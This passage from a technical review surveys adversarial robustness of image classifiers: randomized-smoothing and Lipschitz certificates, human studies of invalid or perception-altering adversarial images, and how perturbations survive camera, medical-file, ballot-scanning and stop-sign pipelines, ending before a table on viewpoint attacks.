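where *p* is the lowest possible vote share of the top class and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from the vote share alone, because a classifier with exactly this worst-case boundary could exist.

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image equally, the guarantee holds only for changes of up to 1.16/388 = 0.0030 per value, or about 0.76 of one level. It therefore does not cover a one-level change to every value, although the noise has a standard deviation of about 128 levels.

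Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the vote share has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. For the lower limit to reach 99%, "cat" needs roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. Even if every vote is for "cat", the lower limit is only about 99.993%, which caps the radius at 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

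Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the votes. Classifying a photograph without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but with so few votes the smoothed classifier gave no answer 12% of the time.

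A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ can differ from image to image, provided it stays constant within each certified region.

### Why smoothing weakens for L-infinity budgets

Smoothing works poorly for the L-infinity norm because an attacker can change all *n* values in an image in the same direction. Raising each value by ε shifts their sum by ε*n*, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√*n*, so the shift equals ε√*n*/σ standard deviations and grows with the size of the image. This would easily fool a network whose output depended only on the sum, and a guarantee based only on vote shares must hold for such a network too.

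Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, turned this argument into a limit for any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value. If the top two classes have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the largest L-infinity radius that anyone can certify is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2n}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

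For σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, this limit is about 2.3 levels on a 224 by 224 image. Noise with a better shape could therefore improve on the 0.76 of a level certified with Gaussian noise by a factor of three at most. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation can certify less than 0.003 of a level, although it might seem the natural match for an L-infinity budget.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* extends the result to any noise, including noise that is not independent between pixels. For a fixed L-infinity budget and a fixed gap between the top two vote shares, the noise variance must grow in proportion to *n* for at least 99% of the values.

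Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images also tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same content. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. But this tolerance is too small for the usual perturbation budgets. With Gaussian noise and a 99% vote share, certifying a budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image would require σ = 5.2, over five times the full range from black to white. Averaging pixels to reduce that noise to a third of the range would shrink the image to 14 by 14 pixels.

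### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives leading results from 2026 for the three kinds of proof. The smoothing figures come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), the Lipschitz figures from Hu and colleagues, and the interval-trained figures from Melis and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and only 200 classes.

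| Dataset | Norm and radius | Kind of proof | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | Interval training, exact verifier | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Interval training, exact verifier | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Lipschitz | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.75 | Smoothing | 44.3% |
| TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | Interval training, exact verifier | 28.2% |
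| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Lipschitz | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.5 | Smoothing | 32.7% |

The Lipschitz result of 81.7% applies to an L2 radius of 36/255, which allows only about 0.65 of a level per value when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally. Even the larger L2 radius of 1.5, spread equally over a 224 by 224 photograph, allows slightly less than one level per value. Attack-based tests on ImageNet usually allow four levels per value.

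Smoothing remains ahead on ImageNet. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of a sample of 500 photographs at an L2 radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. At a radius of 1.5, smoothing combined with adversarial training reached 38% in 2019, so 32.7% is not a record. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that smoothing with diffusion models beats its own method on ImageNet but takes 9 to 12 times as long.

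### What a certificate leaves out

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. One difficulty is that a certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image. In the smoothing example the radius is 1.16, but sensor grain with a standard deviation of one level has an L2 norm of about 1.5 on a 224 by 224 picture, so a second photograph of the same still scene would probably fall outside the certified region. The first photograph's certificate therefore doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier would give the second the same label, although it almost certainly would.

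The proof also depends on the chosen norm. An L2 radius of 1.16 does not cover a small white sticker, which can easily change the image by ten times that distance, or a slight shift of the whole picture.

A certificate shows only that a decision is stable, so a certified decision can still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a cat "dog", a verifier can certify "dog" for every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but computing it requires correct labels, which a system in use does not have. The 8/255 network of Melis and colleagues mislabels 46% of unaltered test images, and some of those wrong answers may well be certifiable.

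Each smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being false. Hu and colleagues consider even 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical, and object that reducing it requires many more noisy copies, but the extra computation is often modest. In the example with a 99% vote share, reducing the risk to one in a million would take about 50 more votes for "cat" out of the same 100,000. A more practical weakness is that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the vote so close that the classifier declines to answer.

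Finally, most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then altered the networks' parameters to magnify rounding errors about a million times, with little loss of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the difference, and an attack refuted at least 370 of its CIFAR-10 certificates, or 7.9%. A new certifier that allows for rounding rejected every certificate these attacks had refuted, and took only milliseconds per image.

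## Where pixel distance and human judgement disagree

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both compare a classifier's answer on an altered image with the label of the original. The comparison is fair only if people still see the same object in the altered image. Changing pixel values by one level almost never affects what people see, but an attacker who can change every value by 128 levels can turn any picture grey. The usual limits on pixel changes fall between these extremes, and researchers seldom show people the attacked images.

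An adversarial image is invalid if it stays within the perturbation budget but people no longer see the object its label names. If a classifier changes its prediction on such an image, a benchmark counts an error, even though a person would have changed their answer too.

### A predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why the best CIFAR-10 networks still failed on more than a quarter of attacked images. They began with scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. To fit them, they adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, with a budget of 8/255. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their main formula for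 the loss is

$$J = \frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{N^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where *p* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving both takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times the computation. The 0.48 remains however large the network and the dataset become.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies using a straight line fitted to their trained networks. Accuracy under attack is about 125.8% minus 75 percentage points for each unit of loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90% by their estimate, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation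 used for their best network, which reached 73.7%.

Both numbers are rough. The best network's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.70, so the plateau depends on extending the line well beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The line must also bend somewhere, since at a loss of zero it would give an accuracy of 126%. A second formula in the same paper has a loss limit of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. If the synthetic images come from one of the best generators they tried, instead of being perfect, the plateau is about 84%. The estimate of 10³⁰ is even less certain, because the computation needed rises steeply near a plateau. By the main formula, a target accuracy one percentage point lower would take several hundred times less computation.

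The laws were more reliable within the range of the data. They implied that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, then beat it by about one point.

### The 727 invalid images

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formulas or from attacked images that nobody can classify correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified, either unaltered or under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled each altered image with one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

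On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25% below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images made up 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the whole test set.

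They describe 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, meaning that most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. In one example, an attacked horse looks like a dog. The remaining invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

| Test images | Best network | Average person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.5% | 96.5% |

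The estimates of human accuracy assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack. Nobody showed them those images, so their true accuracy is probably lower. The close match between 90.5% and the predicted plateau is therefore weaker support for the scaling laws than it looks. The human figure also depends on which network was attacked, because attacking a different network would have produced different images.

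Only three people judged the images, and all belonged to the team whose explanation was being tested. They were familiar with CIFAR-10, which may have helped them recognise altered images that other people would not. However, the validity rule does not require the judges to have recognised the original. They mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals on average, so some of the 727 images may have been unrecognisable before the attack. The count could be too high or too low, and an independent study with more participants might change it considerably.

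The study is better evidence that invalid images exist at 8/255 than that they make up 7.3% of the test set. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports informally that successful attacks on a CIFAR-100 defence at this budget "not infrequently" had a similar effect on people. CIFAR images are probably unusually easy to spoil, because objects are already hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels.

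Even if all 727 images are invalid, most of the network's errors remain. The other 1,902 errors, 19% of the test set, were on images that the judges could still recognise by the study's rule.

### Perturbations that change what people report

The invalid images came from attacks on a robust network, which seems to matter. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations designed with an ordinary ResNet50 and with adversarially trained versions of it. They altered photographs of animals from nine categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. In an online experiment with 119 people, participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category.

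With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations designed with one of the robust networks changed about 90% of people's reports, while those of the same size designed with the ordinary network barely changed any. Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance. At a budget of 30, participants reported that category 60% of the time, whereas blending in part of a real photograph from the category had almost no effect at that size. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so brief viewing does not explain the result.

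The likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network resist faint pixel changes that line up with its gradient. These changes can fool an ordinary network, but people do not respond to them. To fool the adversarially trained network, an attack has to alter more substantial features that people also use, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur.

An L2 budget of 30 is much larger than those in most attack research, and the usual budget for ImageNet is 3. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, a norm of 30 changes each value by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. A norm of 3 changes each value by about two levels. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence that people misread photographs after changes of a few levels. Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations low-norm because random noise of the same size does not stop people recognising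 the object, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

Smaller perturbations also had an effect, though a weaker one. With the most effective robust network, people reported the chosen category 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, an average change of six levels per pixel value. People were still harder to fool than networks, needing roughly twice as large a perturbation as a second robust network for the same rate of changed answers.

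### Small biases in human choice

Perturbations designed with ordinary networks can affect people too, but the effects are small and take special experiments to detect. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 levels, enough to notice on the screen. The researchers designed them using ten networks, each with an added first layer that imitates the eye's blur away from the centre of gaze, to bring the networks closer to human sight.

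People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so reduced image quality alone does not explain the errors. In another condition, neither option was correct. For example, participants saw an airplane altered by 40 levels towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, they picked the perturbation's target label.

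Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the comparison of cats and dogs without a time limit, and people mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of those with the flipped perturbation. The flipped perturbation is an imperfect control because it covers different parts of the animal, so part of the effect may still come from hiding useful details.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed experiments with smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants said which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, which looked more like a truck. Neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed, so even a slight influence could change the choice. Asking both questions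 about the same pair also ruled out a simple preference for the less distorted picture.

With changes of only two levels, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on this work, one of the researchers describes the human effect as a bias of 2 to 3% and worries that AI might one day use stronger such effects to manipulate people.

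The bias is reliable because almost 400 people took part in each experiment, but it amounts to only two extra choices in a hundred on a question without a right answer. That rate of choice is far below the 75% that an experimenter might use to define a just-noticeable difference. Changes of two levels can therefore be imperceptible by that standard and still measurably influence people. They do not make people see a cat instead of an omelette. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to label single pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

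### How far people and networks agree

Some researchers have argued that people and networks agree much more closely. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly studied a different kind of image, patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In one experiment, they showed participants 48 such patterns and asked them to choose a label for each from a list of 48. They reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

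Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images on average, and that none of the 335 participants in two versions of the experiment did so for half of them. The 90% is the share of participants whom the original study counted as agreeing with the network. Guessing would match the network on one image out of 48 on average, so the study counted everyone who matched it on two or more, and half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network.

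An average of 10% is still well above the 2% expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues such as colour. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, all chosen to fit the pattern's visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. In another experiment, the researchers used a standard gradient method to make patterns resembling television static, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

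They accept that Elsayed and colleagues showed that perturbed photographs really do affect people, but point out that the effect was small. Human accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points, while networks confidently gave wrong answers. All of these comparisons used ordinary networks, so their results do not conflict with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues later obtained with robust ones.

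### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. They argue that training a network to ignore every change within a perturbation budget can cause this failure, because some of those changes alter what the image shows.

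Suppose changing an image of a handwritten 3 by 0.35 in the L-infinity norm makes people see a 5, while thickening the pen stroke changes the image by 0.6 and leaves it a 3. A network that is robust only up to 0.3 may misread the thicker 3. If it is robust up to 0.4, it must label the 5 as a 3. No single budget prevents both errors, because the 5 is closer to the original under this norm than the thicker 3 is. A distance that always placed images of the same object closer together than images of different objects would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

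They tested the argument on MNIST digits, the only image collection for which networks had become robust to large changes. A program searched for small alterations that would turn each digit into another, and a researcher made further examples by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, or 102 levels, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 digits and the researcher on 44 of 50.

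One network was certified to be at least 87% accurate under all changes of this size. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, since the network's answers did stay the same. But it relied on the original labels being correct throughout the budget, and many of these images had changed enough that their original labels were wrong.

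Undefended networks did better on this test. Among images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. These percentages come from few images, because the program succeeded on only about a fifth of the digits with changes of this size. However, Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks and found that the larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the less often it agreed with people.

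Such networks can still score well on ordinary test images because the training data contain shortcuts that survive large changes. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, although it is presumably a poor clue to handwritten 8s in general. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

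A change of 102 levels is far larger than the few-level changes used with photographs, which have much finer detail than black-and-white digits. But the same conflict can arise in photographs where the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the bird easy to recognise. A network whose classification stayed the same under every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

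The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that CIFAR-10 networks may face the same problem at 8/255. If 7.3% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, a network could score above 92.7% only by keeping the old label on some of them. Training may already encourage this. In one example, the weaker attack used during training changed an image of a horse so that people could take it for either a horse or a dog, and training would still have rewarded the answer "horse".

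An attacker can also alter an image until the object disappears without changing the network's answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images until they looked like coloured noise, yet the attacked network still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. A second network, standing in for human observers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The changes were very large, averaging about 74 levels per value, and the pilot test supporting the comparison had only five participants. People saw a different digit in the images that Tramèr and colleagues made, so the original label was wrong. Borji's images may show no object at all, in which case none of the ten labels the classifier must choose from is correct.

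### Images designed to divide robust classifiers

Perturbations designed with robust networks can strongly affect people, so these networks might divide images into categories much as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the best of which had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

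A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until two networks confidently gave the image different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Repeating this for all six pairs of networks and every combination of eight classes produced 1,008 images. Sixty people recruited online each saw 168 of the images and chose between the two labels without a time limit.

When Reznik and colleagues tested each network on images designed to make it disagree with another network, it matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not simply guessing. The networks did no better on images that all ten viewers had labelled the same way, or on answers that participants had marked as certain.

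The design partly determines this result. Whenever two networks give opposite answers, exactly one matches the person, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%. But one network could have matched people's choices far more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one network's categories, and that network matched their choices about 86% of the time. No network stood out like this with real participants.

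In a less demanding comparison, seventeen other robust networks, which the search program had not targeted, matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average. This was better than chance but below the 81.3% rate at which participants matched each other. Networks with higher accuracy under attack were not significantly closer to people.

Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that these disagreements are not failures of pixel-level robustness. Adversarial training at 4/255 trains a network to keep its answer when each pixel of a photograph changes by at most four levels. The generated images were not confined to that range, and the training does not directly teach the network how to label them. The measured 62.3% is therefore still valid, but it is not evidence that the network categorises unfamiliar images as people do.

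The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it also does not show that adversarial training makes networks less like people. In earlier experiments with digits and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people's judgements usually matched the robust network's when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

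## How altered pixels reach medical, vehicle and other vision systems

In most experiments on faint perturbations, the attacker edits an image's pixel values and passes them straight to the classifier. A deployed system usually gets its images from a camera or scanner, and each step on the way to the model can weaken a small change. Whether an invisible perturbation reaches the model intact depends mainly on where in this process the attacker can alter the data.

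### From the scene to the model

A typical camera image goes through five steps before a model sees it.

1. A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor. No lens is perfect, so each point on the sensor also gets some light meant for its neighbours.
2. The sensor turns light into numbers and adds random noise. In most colour cameras, each sensor element measures only red, green or blue, and software estimates the two missing colours from nearby elements.
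3. Processing software reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts colour and brightness.
4. Compression discards fine detail that people are unlikely to miss.
5. Resizing fits the picture to the model's input, for example 224 by 224 pixels.

Anyone who can edit an image file can set every pixel value exactly. That might be the sender, an employee with access to the storage system or an intruder who has broken into it. Before the sensor records the picture, an attacker can paint an object, shine a light on it or stick something to the lens, but can't set individual pixel values, because the effect on each pixel depends on distance, angle, focus and lighting.

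Blur removes the finest patterns first. Suppose printed stripes one pixel wide would alternately raise and lower a grey area by 8 levels without blur, and the lens gives each pixel half of its own light and a quarter of each side neighbour's. A bright stripe then changes by 0.5 × 8 − 2 × 0.25 × 8 = 0 levels, so the stripes vanish. Stripes two pixels wide keep half their strength, but people see coarser stripes more easily.

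Sensor noise alone does little to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, because random pixel changes mostly cancel out in the classifier's score, while the perturbation's changes are aligned and add up. Noise-reduction software can disrupt the perturbation more, because it may smooth it away as if it were grain.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. For one-pixel stripes three levels above and below mid-grey, the strongest pattern has a strength of about 22. At a quality setting of 50 out of 100, the usual step for that pattern is 61, so its strength rounds to zero and the stripes disappear. At a setting of 90, the step is 12, so the strength rounds to 24 and the stripes remain.

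Averaging an image down to a quarter of its width and height typically reduces random changes of 8 levels to 2, but changes that shift neighbouring pixels in the same direction stay at 8. An attacker who edits the file and knows how the system will compress and resize it can therefore look for a perturbation that survives both steps. The effects of a lens, a printer or the weather are much harder to predict.

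### Medical images as files

Medical classifiers usually receive images as files, so an invisible change to the pixels is possible in principle. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on leading published ones and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They limited the perturbation to 0.02 in the L-infinity norm, which means each pixel value could change by at most about five 8-bit levels if the values ran from 0 to 1.

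| Task | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The percentages are the share of test images classified correctly. The black-box attacks used a separately trained network with the same design as the target, which favours the attacker. But according to the paper, most successful medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few public ImageNet networks, so a real attacker might well guess the design. The paper calls the changes imperceptible but includes no test of whether viewers could see them.

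In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples could plausibly enter real use in health care, because so much money depends on medical records. They put US medical fraud at $250 billion and describe how some providers routinely bill for more expensive services than they performed. Suppose an insurer will pay for removing a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest clinic might first submit photographs of other patients' malignant moles. If the insurer then checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could add an invisible perturbation to the patient's own photograph, which would make the classifier label the mole malignant and still pass the identity check.

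In this scenario, the attacker does need the altered picture to look like a particular original. Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a compelling example of this in 2018 and found none. However, the scenario requires an insurer that relies on a classifier and lets the claimant supply the file, and simpler tricks might also work. The 2019 article notes that rotating a picture to a chosen angle can also fool a classifier, and a dermatologist could do that by turning the camera.

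The article suggests a defence that is independent of the classifier. The imaging device could calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and store it at capture. Changing one pixel by one level would almost certainly change the hash, so investigators could detect a perturbation too small to see. A hash can't reveal tampering before capture, such as a patterned sticker on the lens of a retinal camera, which the 2018 paper also considers.

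Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a radiologist could easily catch an attack even when the perturbation is invisible, because the classifier's diagnosis would not match what the image shows. This is plausible for clear cases, but Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to choose borderline ones, on which specialists already disagree. A payment system may also have no doctor checking each image.

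Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a different attack, which changes the visible evidence. They trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms of women with cancer. Their classifier had correctly labelled 363 of 438 real test images, and it changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of those 363 (69.1%). The attack succeeded in 42 of 44 cases when removing cancer and in 209 of 319 when inserting it.

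Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images was real, without knowing that half were altered. Afterwards they studied 100 real images beside altered versions and judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images detected, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
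| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Before training, the readers detected 29% to 71% of the altered images, but these rates do not rank them fairly because they also differed in how often they rejected real images. The second reader detected 51% of the altered images but rejected 35% of the real ones, while the third detected 35% and rejected almost no real ones. After training, the least experienced reader rejected real images more often than altered ones.

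These results are poor evidence about invisible perturbations, because the generators changed the anatomy shown in the images. A mammogram with the tumour removed no longer shows evidence of cancer, so "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the image, although it is wrong about the patient. When the altered images were labelled by what they now appeared to show, the classifier ranked a random cancer image above a random cancer-free one 94% of the time, compared with 82% for real images. The radiologists judged only whether the images were real, so the study doesn't show how often the forgeries would have led them to misdiagnose patients.

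Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, used small pixel changes to attack a network that helps to choose settings for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sections from X-rays. The network predicts how confident a person would be, on a scale from 0 to 3, that a scan contains a faint object, and where the object is. The scans showed a plastic test block with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 millimetres wide, not patients.

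The fast gradient sign method changed the network's confidence score on up to 75% of images and its judgement of the object's position on about 42% at moderate strengths. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on just over half of the images for each task. Adversarial training reduced that success rate to 7%, or 13% when the training also covered attacks on position, with no significant loss of performance on ordinary scans. But with larger perturbations, the fast gradient sign method could still change the score on about 60% of images.

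The 75% figure counts any change in the confidence score, so a shift from 3 to 2 is a success even if the network's output still indicates that an object is probably present. Balli and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but report no test with viewers. The strongest perturbations they describe this way had a strength of 0.05, or about 13 levels on an 8-bit scale if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. A change that large could well be visible on a smooth grey background.

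### Printed and scanned ballots

A perturbation is harder to preserve when the attacker prints the image and a camera or scanner records it. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance, but codes printed on each page let software find and straighten the pictures. Some altered pictures still fooled the classifier.

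Ballots are also captured under controlled conditions, because a scanner holds the paper flat at a fixed distance. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, the study whose expert panel chose 16/255, examined how printing and scanning affect such attacks. It assumes an attacker who knows the classifier completely and has compromised a ballot printer. The printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the classifier counts them as filled. The study attacked four models of its own, none of which are used in US elections.

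The researchers attacked 1,000 greyscale pictures of bubbles, half blank and half filled, each 40 by 50 pixels. They used six kinds of attack at six strengths against four models, printed the resulting 144,000 examples on a laser printer, scanned them, and aligned the scans with the original layout. A denoising network trained on printed and scanned images cleaned each picture before classification. The table shows the share of bubbles classified correctly under the L-infinity attack.

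| Model | 8/255, digital | 8/255, printed | 16/255, digital | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 25.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.1% | 97.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Linear classifier | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

An attack can succeed completely and still leave accuracy at 50%, because a model often misread every blank bubble while reading every filled one correctly. At a budget of 8/255, however, printing, scanning and denoising undid nearly all of the attacks. Averaged over the models, the root-mean-square difference between the digital and printed versions of the L-infinity noise was about 16 levels, as large as the 16/255 budget.

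The attack that reduced CaiT's accuracy to 54.0% used stronger noise than any expert on the panel had accepted for that model. The six election security experts looked at printed examples and picked the strongest noise they considered undetectable, separately for each attack and model. The study then used the most common choice for all four models. For CaiT, every expert had chosen 4/255 or 8/255, but the attack used 16/255. At 8/255, the printed attack caused errors on only 3% of bubbles.

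The L2 results give stronger evidence that a faint attack can survive printing. With an L2 budget of 2, CaiT's accuracy on printed bubbles fell to 50.3%, and four of the six experts had accepted noise at least that strong. Even a budget of 1, which allows a root-mean-square change of up to 5.7 levels over the 2,000 pixels, lowered accuracy to 81.3%. No expert set a limit below 1, but that was the weakest L2 noise offered, so the two who chose it may have noticed even that. The experts' choices also record what they judged undetectable, not a measured detection rate.

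The attacker did not adapt the noise to the printer, scanner or denoiser, and noise adapted to them might survive more often. L1 attacks, which tend to make larger changes to fewer pixels, were the most effective against three of the four models when printed, although L2 and L-infinity attacks had been at least as effective in digital form.

The study also calculates how many ballots an attacker would have to alter. Suppose 50% of voters choose candidate B, 48% choose A and 2% leave the race blank. On an altered ballot, a blank vote registers as a vote for A, and a vote for B registers as two votes. With 100,000 ballots, the attacker would need to alter about 4.8% of them for a 95% chance that A wins. This assumes that officials discard double votes, that the noise works every time and that nobody counts the paper ballots by hand. On an altered ballot marked for B, a person would see one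 filled bubble and another that looks blank.

### The dispute over changing viewpoints

A camera on a moving car captures a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would defeat existing attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects within a scene. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances, equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

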